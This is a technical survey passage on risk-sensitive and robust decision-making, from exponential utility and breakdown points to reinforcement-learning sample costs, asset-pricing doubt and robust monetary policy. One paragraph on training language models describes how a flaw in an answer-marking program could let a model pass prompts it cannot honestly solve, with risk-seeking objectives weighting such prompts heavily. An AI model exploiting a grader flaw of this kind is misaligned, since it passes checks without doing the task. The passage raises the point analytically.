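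The recursive version has its own drawback, because V is no longer the certainty equivalent of any total and depends on when the agent learns things as well as on what it receives. Suppose B's reward arrives ten steps from now, again with θ = 20 and γ = 0.9. Leaving aside the discount for the wait, B is worth 4.03 if its outcome is settled at the last step and 6.08 if it is settled at the first, even though the agent cannot act on the information. Mortensen and Talebi add that the recursive objective discourages an agent from entering a risky state at any step, whereas an objective for the whole run may allow a visit. This can be desirable or overcautious, depending on the application.

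Some researchers keep the exponential of the discounted total and accept an approximation. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) show in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* that the step-by-step equation for this objective has an error term, which disappears only when the discount factor γ is 1. They use γ = 0.99 and ignore the error term.

### A control problem and its breakdown point

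A one-step control problem shows how doubt changes behaviour and where the method stops working. A system starts at x, and the target is zero. The controller adds u, which moves the system to m = x + u, and then a random shock w with mean zero and variance one moves it to m + w. The cost is u² + (m + w)².

For costs, the adversary maximises and the certainty equivalent is θ log E[exp(cost/θ)]. With a Gaussian shock and θ above 2, this works out as

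u² + km² − (θ/2) log(1 − 2/θ), where k = θ/(θ − 2).

The last term doesn't depend on u, so the controller minimises u² + k(x + u)², which gives u = −kx/(1 + k). With no doubt about the model, k is 1 and the controller removes half of x. At θ = 4, k is 2 and it removes two thirds.

| θ | k | Share of x that the controller removes | Worst-case mean of the shock | Worst-case variance of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
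| no doubt | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.25m | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | m | 2 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.83 | 4m | 5 |
| 2.1 | 21 | 0.95 | 20m | 21 |

The adversary's shock pushes the system further off target, in proportion to m. The controller can weaken this push by making m smaller, so doubt makes it act more strongly here, although in other models, including some of central banks, doubt weakens the response. In Jacobson's game, an opponent's push d replaces the noise and carries a penalty of θd²/2. The largest value of (m + d)² − θd²/2 over all d is again km², with the same k.

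Suppose x is 10. The controller that makes no allowance for model error sets u to −5, and the cautious controller, with θ = 4, sets u to −6.67. If the model is right, their average costs are 51 and 56.6. If the shock really averages 5, the costs are 126 for the first controller and 114.9 for the cautious one. If it averages −5, they are 26 and 48.2. The cautious controller does better only when the shock's true average is above 1.67, so it protects against error in one direction and does worse when the error is in the other.

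When θ is 2 or less, the formula fails because every action has infinite cost, so the controller cannot rank them. For a large push d, the adversary gains about d² and incurs a penalty of θd²/2. When θ is below 2, the gain grows faster than the penalty, so the adversary can gain without limit by pushing harder, whatever the controller has done. When θ is exactly 2, the leading terms cancel, but the adversary can still gain without limit by pushing harder or by inflating the variance.

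The certainty equivalent gives little warning of this breakdown. Starting from x = 10, it is 98.7 at θ = 2.1 and about 108 at θ = 2.001, then becomes infinite. If the shock has variance σ², breakdown occurs at θ = 2σ².

The point of Glover and Doyle's link is that breakdown marks the limit of what any controller could guarantee. If the system starts at zero and the controller does nothing, the cost equals the square of the shock, a ratio of 1. No controller can achieve a lower ratio of cost to squared shock, because the shock comes after the action. The adversary's penalty is θ/2 per squared unit of push, so the certainty equivalent is finite only when θ/2 is above 1, the best achievable ratio.

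The value of θ below which the controller breaks down rises with the number of steps. For the same problem run over two steps it is 3.41, and it approaches 4 as more steps are added. A designer who chose θ = 3 after testing the controller on a single step would have no usable policy for two.

### What caution costs in data

A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate its baseline model, and risk aversion can make that much harder. Mortensen and Talebi (first version 2025) bound the number of samples an agent needs from a simulator to find a policy within ε of the best one, for rewards between 0 and 1. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, which is also the largest possible discounted total reward. A risk-neutral agent needs a number of samples proportional to H³. For a risk-averse agent, they prove that some problems require at least a multiple of exp(H/θ) and give a method that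 needs at most a multiple of exp(2H/θ). With H = 10 and θ = 1, H³ is 1,000, exp(H/θ) is about 22,000 and exp(2H/θ) is about 485 million.

Two later results closed most of the gap between the bounds. Essakine and Vernade studied an agent that learns by acting in episodes of fixed length, and found a method whose exponential factor matches the lower bound. They also replaced the horizon in the exponent with the largest total reward an episode can yield. If an episode has twenty steps but yields at most 4 in total, the exponential factor at θ = 2 is exp(2), or 7.4, instead of exp(10). For the discounted problem with a simulator, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) report in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* that other researchers have since lowered the upper bound to exp(H/θ) as well, up to a polynomial factor.

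Bahrami and colleagues study an agent that must learn from a fixed set of past data. Their lower bound contains the factor exp(H/θ) + exp(−H/θ) − 2, divided by α². As risk aversion goes to zero, the whole bound approaches the risk-neutral rate, so one can see how much caution adds to it.

| H/θ | Growth of the lower bound relative to a risk-neutral agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
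| 10 | 220 |
| 20 | 1.2 million |

The burden of caution is therefore small as long as θ is not much smaller than the largest total reward, but below that it soon becomes too large to be practical. Doubling the horizon with θ fixed has the same effect on H/θ as halving θ.

To prove their bounds, Essakine and Vernade build a hard problem in which the right action slightly lowers the chance of a disaster whose probability is about exp(−H/θ). The adversary can multiply the odds of such an outcome by up to exp(H/θ), so the disaster weighs heavily in the agent's objective, but the agent typically needs about exp(H/θ) attempts to see it once. These are worst-case bounds, and a problem without such rare disasters may be far easier, but rare disasters are the usual reason for wanting a risk-averse agent.

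In learning algorithms, the same difficulty appears as noise. Moharrami and colleagues analyse a natural method that updates its estimate with the exponential of the cost accumulated between visits to some base state. Depending on the degree of risk aversion, this quantity can have infinite variance, and there is no way to tell in advance whether it will. They cap the exponential and raise the cap slowly during learning. Mirza and colleagues prove that their own methods, which learn from a single continuous run, reach an error of ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Because of the equivalence, this result also applies to an agent that minimises its long-run cost against an adversary.

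The exponentials are also hard for computers to represent. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) trained an agent to cross a ten-by-ten grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per move and 10 for a fall. Moderately risk-averse agents took a longer path away from the edge. At θ = 0.1 the estimated values exploded and the agent never reached its goal. This is unsurprising, because a single fall contributes exp(100), a number with 44 digits. On cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a network that stored the exponentials directly learned a good policy at only one of four settings of risk aversion. A network that stored their logarithms, and took further steps to stabilise its updates, learned a good policy at all four.

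### Agents that meet changed dynamics

If risk aversion protects against a wrong model, a risk-averse agent should cope better when its environment differs slightly from the one it trained in. Noorani and colleagues tested this on cart-pole by changing the length of the pole. They trained agents for 2,000 episodes with a length of 0.5, then ran each for 1,000 episodes at lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, using ten random seeds. In a second task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the first link had a length of 1.0 in training and 0.7 to 1.3 in the tests.

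On cart-pole, the risk-neutral and risk-averse agents had similar average rewards at the training length. At other lengths, the risk-neutral agents' rewards fell quickly, while the risk-averse agents' rewards stayed stable over a wider range. On the pendulum, the benefit was smaller, and for one of the two algorithms it appeared only for small changes. Noorani and colleagues present these results as graphs and give no summary number for how much performance the risk-averse agents kept.

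The adversary may not explain the improvement. In cart-pole, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, so changing the pole's length leads to states that have zero probability under the training model. The relative entropy between the test and training models is therefore infinite, and the theorem that Noorani and colleagues prove about nearby models does not apply to their test.

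The size of the effect is also suspicious. One of their risk-averse agents used θ = 1,000. Cart-pole normally gives a reward of 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted total stays below 100, and the adversary could change the odds between any two outcomes by a factor of at most exp(0.1), or about 1.11. Such an agent should behave almost like a risk-neutral one. Yet they report that any small amount of risk aversion was enough for stable behaviour, and that risk-seeking agents were also somewhat more robust than risk-neutral ones.

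A change in how the agents learn would explain this better. Noorani and colleagues point out that the exponential acts like a baseline, a term that researchers subtract from the reward to make learning less noisy. They also had to train the risk-neutral version of one algorithm for 5,000 episodes to reach a similar level. The experiments are therefore evidence that these algorithms can produce sturdier policies, but only weak evidence that they do so by guarding against nearby models.

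When the agent's policy is random, as it was in these experiments, the exponential also applies to the randomness in the agent's own choices. In Granados and Pacheco's formulas, the adversary reweights the transitions by the value of the next state and the policy by the value of each action. Part of the agent's caution therefore guards against its own unlucky choices, which a designer could prevent by making the policy deterministic.

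Granados and Pacheco compared their method with that of Noorani and colleagues on three simulated robots, a swimmer, a cheetah and an ant, with ten seeds each. They added random noise to the reward in part of each course, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first two robots and 7 for the ant. Their agents learned to avoid the noisy part and outperformed the older method in every task. But the noise was present during training, so the experiment tested whether the agents would avoid a known risk, not how they would perform if the model turned out to be wrong.

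### The opposite sign

Reversing the sign of θ makes the agent risk-seeking and turns the adversary into a helper:

θ log E_P[exp(R/θ)] = max over Q of { E_Q[R] − θ KL(Q‖P) }.

The agent now plans for the best nearby model. At θ = 30 the helper lowers the probability of B's loss from 0.1 to 0.04, and the agent values B at 8.04, above B's average reward of 7. The guarantee becomes an upper bound on reward, which doesn't protect against a wrong model. If the true model is Q, the average reward is at most the agent's value plus θ times the relative entropy between Q and P.

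*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) treats risk-averse and risk-seeking control as one problem. The controller minimizes the Rényi divergence between its distribution over paths and a target distribution in which lower-cost paths are exponentially more likely. An order above 1 gives a risk-averse controller, which avoids paths that are rare under the target, while an order below 1 gives a risk-seeking controller, which tries to cover every path that is likely under the target. The result requires the controls to act on the system through the same channels as the noise.

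Risk-seeking objectives have a use in training language models to reason. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's pass rate on a prompt is p, the risk-seeking certainty equivalent of its mark is θ log(1 − p + p exp(1/θ)). As θ shrinks towards zero, maximising the average of this over prompts becomes the same as maximising the average of log p, which is the objective of a training method called MaxRL. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares MaxRL with other training methods and describes it in terms of maximum likelihood, without mentioning risk.

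Sun and colleagues show that the methods differ in how heavily they weight each prompt. REINFORCE, the basic method, maximises the average pass rate and gives every prompt a weight of 1. For a prompt with pass rate p, MaxRL's weight is 1/p, and that of GRPO, a widely used method, is about 1/√(p(1 − p)). An extremely risk-averse objective would have a weight of 1/(1 − p).

| Pass rate | REINFORCE | MaxRL (risk-seeking) | GRPO | Risk-averse limit |
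|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 100 |

Risk-seeking training focuses on prompts that the model almost never solves, while risk-averse training focuses on removing the last few failures from prompts that it nearly always solves. GRPO does some of each, because the weight it gives a prompt is the geometric mean of the risk-seeking and risk-averse weights. Sun and colleagues propose CurveRL, which instead sets a prompt's weight according to how its pass rate ranks among those of the other prompts. CurveRL outperformed GRPO in their tests.

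Optimism is less risky here than in a controller. The only randomness is in the model's choice of words, so the helper can only favour answers that the model already sometimes writes. Training then moves the model towards those answers, which makes the optimistic assumption true. This would not hold if random events outside the model decided whether an answer passed, because training cannot change their probabilities.

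It also depends on the marking program being right. Suppose the model cannot solve a prompt honestly, but one answer in a thousand passes because of a flaw in the program. REINFORCE gives this prompt a weight of 1, GRPO a weight of 32, and the risk-seeking objective a weight of 1,000.

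## How much doubt to allow: statistical detection and asset prices

The equivalence between exponential utility and model doubt does not determine θ, the adversary's penalty, but the agent's choice can depend on it. For example, if the agent must choose between a certain 5 and option B, which has a 0.1 chance of losing 20, it takes B at θ = 30 and the certain 5 at θ = 20. One could set θ by asking people about gambles if it describes a taste for risk, but if it describes doubt about a model, evidence about the model should help to set it.

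The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed that an agent should fear only models that it could not easily distinguish from its baseline model using the available data. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, present this as a change to rational expectations, the standard assumption in macroeconomics that people inside a model know its true probabilities. Econometricians with a few decades of records often cannot choose between rival models, and the usual defence of rational expectations, that people would eventually notice any error, could require unlimited data. Anderson and colleagues give the agent the same limited records as the econometricians, and therefore similar doubts.

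### The detection error probability

Suppose a tester has a record of T observations and knows that it is equally likely to have come from the baseline model P or the adversary's worst-case model Q. The tester uses a likelihood-ratio test, which picks the model under which the record is more probable. The detection error probability, p, is the average of the probability of picking Q when P is true and the probability of picking P when Q is true. It is 0.5 if the models are identical and close to zero if the test would almost always pick the right one.

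To calibrate θ, one picks a trial value, solves the agent's problem to find Q, and calculates p. If p is too low, the agent is worrying about a model that the data would probably have ruled out, so θ should be larger.

For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the worst-case model lowers the mean by w = σ/θ standard deviations. Each observation then adds a normally distributed amount to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with variance w² and a mean of w²/2 in favour of the true model. After T observations, the total has a mean of Tw²/2 and a standard deviation of w√T. The tester errs if the total has the wrong sign, which means falling w√T/2 standard deviations below its mean. So

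p = Φ(−w√T/2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1, this gives:

| Observations | p at θ = 10 | p at θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

With 200 observations, θ = 10 allows a reasonable amount of doubt, since the tester would be wrong about one time in four. θ = 5 is harder to defend, although with only 50 observations it would be as reasonable as θ = 10 is with 200. To keep p constant, θ has to double each time the number of observations quadruples. No theory sets the cut-off for p. Anderson and colleagues judge models with w somewhat below 0.2 difficult to detect in 200 observations and models with w = 0.4 easy to detect.

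For option B, the tester only has to count losses. With twenty past results, p is 0.21 at θ = 30 and 0.10 at θ = 20. With a hundred, p falls to 0.035 at θ = 30 and 0.002 at θ = 20. An agent that ignores any model with p below 0.05 can therefore use θ = 20 after twenty results, which leads it to take the certain 5. After a hundred results, it has to use a θ above 30, so it takes B.

For more complicated models, economists usually simulate many records under each model and count how often the test picks the wrong one. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, reports that this took 200,000 to a million simulations for a single value of p, and shows that an exact formula works for several common models of consumption. Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound on p, which for normal distributions is ½ exp(−Tw²/8). The bound is loose,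 giving 0.39 at θ = 10 with 200 observations when the true value is 0.24, but it also applies to models without an exact formula.

### The equity premium

The best-known use of this method is to explain share prices. In the US data used in QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, shares returned an average of 2.27 per cent a quarter and safe bonds 0.32 per cent. The difference is the equity premium. Dividing it by its standard deviation of 7.67 percentage points gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.25.

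The premium investors want for holding risky assets is too large for standard theory to explain. In the standard model, an asset's price is the expected product of its payoff and a discount factor, which is higher when consumption is scarce and extra money is worth more. Because the correlation between an asset's return and the discount factor cannot exceed one in magnitude, the asset's Sharpe ratio cannot exceed the ratio of the discount factor's standard deviation to its mean. This limit is the Hansen–Jagannathan bound, and the discount factor's ratio is called the market price of risk. Consumption growth has a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points a quarter, so if consumers have relative risk aversion κ, the market price of risk is about 0.005κ. It reaches 0.25 only when κ is about 50.

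A person with risk aversion κ = 50 would give up 8.7 per cent of their consumption to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers it by 10 per cent. Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody had found risk aversion of 50 or 100 in people's investments, insurance deductibles, wages for jobs with uncertain earnings, or lotteries.

In the standard model, κ sets both how much people dislike risk and how much they want steady consumption over time. In a growing economy, people with a high κ therefore try to borrow against their higher future income, which pushes up interest rates. With κ = 50, QuantEcon's formula implies a safe interest rate of about 25 per cent a quarter. This second mismatch is the risk-free rate puzzle.

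Tallarini (2000) solved the interest-rate problem by using preferences in which κ affects only attitudes to risk. At κ = 50, the safe rate falls to about 0.9 per cent a quarter and the market price of risk still reaches the bound. But this still required a κ of 50, in a model where shocks to consumption are permanent (a random walk). If consumption instead returns slowly to a trend, κ has to be higher. The QuantEcon lecture gives about 75 for this case, but under its own formulas that value produces a market price of risk of only 0.08. Reaching the bound requires a κ of about 245, which is close to the 250 that Okubo attributes to later work by Hansen, Sargent and a co-author.

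That work is Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, who reinterpret Tallarini's κ as a measure of doubt. Tallarini's preferences are the discounted recursive form of exponential utility, with the logarithm of consumption as the reward. If γ is the discount factor, then

θ = 1/[(1 − γ)(κ − 1)].

With γ = 0.995 per quarter, κ = 50 corresponds to θ = 4.1. On this reading, the consumer has logarithmic utility, which by itself implies κ = 1, and fears that consumption will grow more slowly than the baseline model predicts.

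A typical shock permanently changes consumption by 0.5 per cent, which changes the consumer's discounted utility by 0.005/(1 − 0.995) = 1. This is the normal case above with σ = 1, so at θ = 4.1 the adversary lowers the mean of each shock by 0.245 standard deviations. This reduces annual consumption growth from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. Okubo calculates that a tester with the 235 quarters of data that Barillas and colleagues used would confuse the two models with probability 0.030. For the model with a trend, at κ = 250, the probability is 0.028.

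| p | κ, random walk | κ, return to trend | Feared growth, random walk (% a year) | Market price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 23 | 110 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 34 | 168 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 215 | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | 50 | 245 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 62 | 303 | 1.4 | 0.32 |

Nearly all of the market price of risk in the table comes from doubt. The discount factor of a consumer with logarithmic utility is almost constant, but doubt multiplies it by the likelihood ratio between the worst-case and baseline models. This ratio has a standard deviation of about w, which Barillas and colleagues call the price of model uncertainty.

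They also find that a given p gives nearly the same asset prices in both models of consumption, even though the values of κ differ greatly. This makes p a better unit of doubt than κ, but it is not separate evidence that investors have such doubts, because in both models p and the price of model uncertainty depend on the same quantity, w, and so must move together. Anderson and colleagues prove a more general version of this link. In a model of household saving where w changes over time, a price of 0.10 corresponds to a p of 0.23, while the same price corresponds to a p of 0.24 when w is constant.

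Taste and doubt lead to different predictions when the environment changes. Anderson and colleagues point out that a taste for risk should stay the same if consumption becomes more persistent, so θ should too, whereas an agent that fears only models with a given p would have to change its θ. Within a single environment, asset prices cannot separate the two explanations. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* notes that separating them takes either more data, such as surveys of professional forecasters, or more theory.

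### Whether investors could reasonably fear this much

Barillas and colleagues conclude that plausible values of p bring the price of model uncertainty close to the Hansen–Jagannathan bound. Anderson and colleagues more cautiously write that plausible doubts account for a substantial fraction of the premium but not all of it. The table fits the cautious conclusion better, because the market price of risk is about two thirds of the level needed to match the data at p = 0.10 and just under half at p = 0.20.

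Even p = 0.10 may allow too much doubt. The detection error probability is an average over all the records that the two models might have produced, so it depends on the length of the actual record but not on its contents. Economists fit the baseline to that record, so the baseline's growth rate matches the average growth in the data. The data are therefore exp(Tw²/2) times as likely under the baseline as under the worst-case model. This ratio is about 4 at p = 0.20, 27 at p = 0.10 and more than 1,000 at p = 0.03.

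Standard errors lead to the same conclusion. The feared growth rate is 1.7 standard errors below the estimate at p = 0.20, 2.6 at p = 0.10, 3.3 at p = 0.05 and 3.8 at p = 0.03. Only the first is within two standard errors, although QuantEcon argues that learning does not remove the fear because the feared rate stays inside or very near that band for p between 0.05 and 0.20. Doubt about average growth can therefore explain perhaps half of the premium without requiring investors to fear a growth rate that their own data strongly contradict.

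Other doubts are harder to dismiss. Bidder and Dew-Becker (2016), in *Long-Run Risk is the Worst-Case Scenario*, consider an investor who is unsure how shocks to the economy play out over time, and whose worst case has long-lasting swings in growth. Doubts about rare disasters are also hard to dismiss. If one model gives a disaster a probability of 0.001 per quarter and another gives it 0.005, a tester with 235 quarters of data would choose the wrong one with probability 0.26. Bidder and Smith (2018), in *Doubts and Variability*, show that an investor with such doubts may act as if disasters and long-run risks exist even when they do not, so high premiums are poor evidence that disasters are likely.

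### The welfare cost of fluctuations

Whether asset prices reflect risk aversion or doubt about the model matters for policy. Lucas estimated that people would permanently give up only about 0.05 per cent of their consumption to be rid of economic fluctuations, which suggests that there is little to gain from smoothing out booms and recessions further. The high risk aversion in Tallarini's model implied a much larger gain.

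QuantEcon splits this gain for the random-walk model at p = 0.10. The consumer would give up about 8.9 per cent of consumption for a smooth path with a guaranteed growth rate, but only 0.25 per cent if they had no doubts. The rest, about 8.7 per cent, is the value of no longer fearing that growth is lower than the baseline predicts. Under Tallarini's interpretation, the whole 8.9 per cent is the cost of fluctuations that people fully understand. Barillas and colleagues interpret asset prices as mostly measuring the value of removing doubt, which means that those prices do not measure the cost of the fluctuations Lucas had in mind.

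The two costs are partly linked, however. If p stays at 0.10, halving the volatility of consumption roughly halves the cost of doubt, because a tester could then detect a smaller shortfall in growth. This benefit would come slowly, since people would first need a long record of the smoother economy.

The cost also depends on how one models doubt. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on relative entropy leaves the worst-case growth rate at p = 0.10 unchanged but doubles the cost of doubt to around 18 per cent.

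### What the test assumes about the data

Anderson and colleagues call their test too simple in some ways. It compares only two models, assumes they are equally likely beforehand, weights both mistakes equally, and requires a decision after a fixed amount of data. The equal weighting is hard to justify for a cautious agent, because wrongly trusting the baseline might cause a disaster, while wrongly fearing the alternative might lose only a little reward. A cut-off for p does not reflect this difference.

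The test also assumes that the process that produced the record will continue. If the economy changed ten years ago, the earlier data still lower p, although they may have little bearing on what happens next. The agent in these models also never uses new data to improve its baseline. Anderson and colleagues defend this by arguing that the alternatives the agent fears take so long to rule out that an agent who discounts the future will treat the doubt as permanent. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that gathers thousands of observations a day, which should raise θ as its record grows.

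A bigger problem arises when two models differ only in situations the record does not cover. Suppose an agent has run a machine at low speed for 200 days and is considering high speed. Under one model the machine is safe at high speed, and under another it will explode. Both models assign the same probability to everything that happened at low speed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and p is 0.5. Another million days at low speed would not change this. Every value of θ passes the test, however small, so the test cannot help the agent choose one.

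This problem doesn't arise in the asset-pricing work because the consumer's past and future come from the same process. An agent that changes its policy has to count only the observations relevant to the new policy. In the normal case with σ = 1, if only 5 of 200 observations are relevant, p at θ = 5 is 0.41 instead of 0.08. Even at θ = 1, p is 0.13.

A designer could apply the method to an agent that enters new situations by letting θ vary with the state and action, making it small where relevant data are scarce. The step-by-step equation for exponential utility still works with such a θ. But where there are no data, θ would go to zero and the agent would value each new action by its worst possible result, so it would refuse almost anything new that could go badly.

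To avoid this, the designer has to assume some connection between old situations and new ones, for instance that the machine's failure rate changes gradually with its speed. Data from low speeds then give some information about high speeds, and the detection error probability falls below 0.5. But the designer cannot use the low-speed data to test whether the connection holds at high speed, and if it doesn't, the calculated p will make the agent too confident.

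The agent could also collect the missing data by trying the new action. For option B, a hundred trials would reduce p at θ = 30 to 0.035. If the baseline is right, the agent should expect to lose 20 about ten times in those trials. These losses are acceptable if the wins cover them, but not if a single loss would destroy the machine.

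## Robust monetary policy and its critics

A central bank has to set interest rates without being sure that its model of the economy is right. In 1967 the economist William Brainard concluded that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly its policy works should react less to bad news than one who is sure.

Suppose the policymaker wants to keep some variable, such as inflation, at a target of zero. A shock x pushes the variable off target, and the policymaker applies a correction u. Each unit of correction moves the variable back by b + e, where b is the average effect and e is a random error with mean zero and variance s². The policymaker misses the target by x − (b + e)u, so the average squared miss is

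(x − bu)² + s²u².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = bx/(b² + s²).

If the shock is 2, b is 1 and s is 0.5, the best correction is 1.6. A policymaker who ignored the uncertainty would choose 2, which would offset the shock on average. But a larger correction also magnifies the error in its effect, so the average squared miss would be 1.0. The smaller correction leaves an average miss of 0.4 but lowers the average squared miss to 0.8.

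Other kinds of uncertainty need not have this effect. If the policymaker is unsure only about an additional shock that does not depend on its action, Brainard's formula does not change. An adversary with a relative-entropy penalty made the controller act more strongly in the earlier one-step control problem, where the noise did not depend on the action, but the same adversary weakens the response in Brainard's problem. If e is normally distributed, the best correction falls from 1.6 to 1.56 at θ = 4 and to 1.40 at θ = 2, because a smaller correction gives the adversary less to exploit.

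### Choosing without probabilities over models

Brainard's policymaker knows the probability distribution of the policy's effect. Later economists objected that a central bank unable to settle on a model of the economy can hardly say how probable each model is. Under the robust alternative, the bank doesn't need these probabilities. It lists the models it takes seriously, finds the largest loss each policy could cause under any of them, and picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

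Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, explains the idea with a puzzle Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile into a forest from a long, straight road, takes a nap, and wakes up not knowing which way the road lies. By walking a mile in any direction and then circling the starting point at that distance, the hiker will reach the road within about 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40 miles, and the hiker can work it out without guessing how likely each direction is.

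An economist has to choose the set of possibilities, whereas in the puzzle the forest determines it. Economists usually start from a baseline model and allow others close to it, and the choice of set turned out to matter a great deal.

### More aggressive interest-rate rules

*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) applied the robust approach to a two-equation model that Rudebusch and Svensson fitted to quarterly US data. In the first equation, inflation depends on its last four values and on the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. A gap of 1 per cent raises inflation by 0.14 points in the next quarter. In the second equation, the output gap depends on its last two values and on the real interest rate, and a rate one point higher lowers the gap by 0.10 points.

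The central bank follows a simple rule that sets its interest rate to a multiple of average inflation over the past year plus a multiple of the output gap, with everything measured from its normal level. The best-known version, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, uses 1.5 and 0.5. Onatski and Stock looked for the multiples that worked best under several kinds of uncertainty.

| Doubt the bank allows for | Multiple of inflation | Multiple of output gap |
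|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any errors, with a limit on their mean square | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Any errors, with a limit on the largest one | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Changes over time in any of the model's relationships | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Changes over time only in how rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

If inflation is two points above target and the output gap is zero, the bank with no doubts raises its rate by 5.4 points, and the bank in the second row raises it by 12.8. According to Onatski and Stock, the second bank raises its rate more because it particularly fears an economy that is unstable without intervention and barely responds to interest rates. Only a very strong response would control such an economy.

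The second row is an extreme case. Onatski and Stock computed the rules that minimise an expected exponential cost, and these form a curve from the first row to the second. The curve reaches 6.42 and 2.75 only when θ has fallen to its breakdown point. The last two rows are also extreme cases, because each gives the only rule that keeps the economy stable under the largest changes that any rule could withstand. When Onatski and Stock allowed only permanent changes in the relationships, the multiple of inflation fell towards 1 as the possible changes grew, so the bank responded less to inflation than it would with no doubt about those relationships.

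### Where the aggression came from

Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, found that a rule designed to withstand any errors could fail under a small change to the model. They re-estimated the two equations with a few extra lags and tested a rule with multiples of 3.10 and 1.41, the most robust rule against unspecified errors in their version of the problem. This rule made the economy unstable under some coefficients inside a 20 per cent confidence region around the new estimates. A version of Taylor's rule kept the economy stable throughout a 60 per cent region.

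The robust rule failed because of the effect Brainard had identified. If the bank misjudges how strongly interest rates affect output, its error grows with the size of its rate changes. A limit on the total size of the errors, whatever their source, does not account for this growth, so the bank sees no danger in large rate changes.

Onatski and Williams then used US data to estimate how much uncertainty to allow for in the model's coefficients and lags, the persistence of shocks, and errors in the first published figures for inflation and output. With their measure of loss, the best rule that ignored this uncertainty had multiples of 2.1 on inflation and 1.2 on the output gap. The best worst-case rule had 2.0 and 1.0, so realistic uncertainty hardly changed the policy. When they counted only uncertainty about fluctuations lasting 6 to 32 quarters, the typical length of a business cycle, the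 multiples fell to 1.5 and 0.5, as in Taylor's rule.

They conclude that the aggressive rules in earlier work probably came from too much emphasis on slow changes. In the Rudebusch–Svensson model, inflation keeps rising as long as output stays above its sustainable level. A small, lasting error can therefore do enormous damage, and it is hard to tell from the data whether such errors exist. A central bank that fears them responds strongly to any sign of inflation.

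This explanation fits the results, but the match with Taylor's rule is less striking than it looks. With weak prior assumptions, every simple rule they tried was unstable in the worst case, so they chose priors that made about 90 per cent of the possible models stable under Taylor's rule. That choice may have helped the rule. They left out slow changes partly because the model was built for short-run fluctuations. This is a good reason to distrust what the model implies about the long run, but the long run is still just as uncertain.

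### When the doubt is too vague

*Avoiding Nash Inflation* (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, 2003), a Federal Reserve Board study, tested robust control on a simulated central bank. In the simulated economy, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, so steady inflation does not reduce it. The bank doesn't know this. Each period it estimates how unemployment varies with inflation, giving recent data more weight, and chooses a rate of inflation accordingly. If the bank ignores its own uncertainty, inflation drifts up towards 5 per cent until, after a run of shocks, the bank concludes that inflation does not reduce unemployment. It then brings inflation down to about zero, and the cycle repeats.

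If this bank's average loss is set to 1, a bank that used Brainard's method had a loss of 1.07. Under robust control against unspecified errors, the loss was 2.52 when the adversary's penalty was 1 per cent above its breakdown value, 1.64 when it was 10 per cent above, and still 1.03 when it was six times the breakdown value.

Robust control did harm because the worst error the bank could imagine was extra unemployment, which it believed inflation would reduce. Under Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's formula, if an ordinary bank's estimates led it to choose 5 per cent inflation, a robust bank with the same estimates and a penalty 10 per cent above the breakdown value would choose about 9.2 per cent.

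The results improved when the bank doubted only the two coefficients in its unemployment equation. When it planned for the worst values within two standard errors, its loss fell to 0.90. With a range of a quarter of a standard error, the loss was 0.79, close to the 0.77 a bank could achieve by committing to low inflation. The worst case now included the possibility that inflation does not reduce unemployment, which was true in the long run. But narrowing the range slightly, to 0.2 standard errors, raised the loss to 1.10. The method worked when the researchers chose the right coefficients to doubt and a wide enough range, but a real central bank would have to choose both without knowing the true economy.

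### Robustness can also mute the response

Barlevy shows that worst-case planning does not always call for stronger action. He returns to Brainard's problem but tells the policymaker only that the error e lies between a lower limit and an upper limit, with zero somewhere between them. If the policy is certain to work in the right direction, the best worst-case correction is

u = x/(b + the midpoint of the two limits).

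With a shock of 2 and b = 1, limits of −0.5 and 0.5 give a correction of 2, the same as without uncertainty. Limits of −0.5 and 1 give 1.6, because the policymaker mainly fears that the policy will be too strong. Limits of −0.9 and 0.5 give 2.5, because the policymaker mainly fears that the policy will be too weak.

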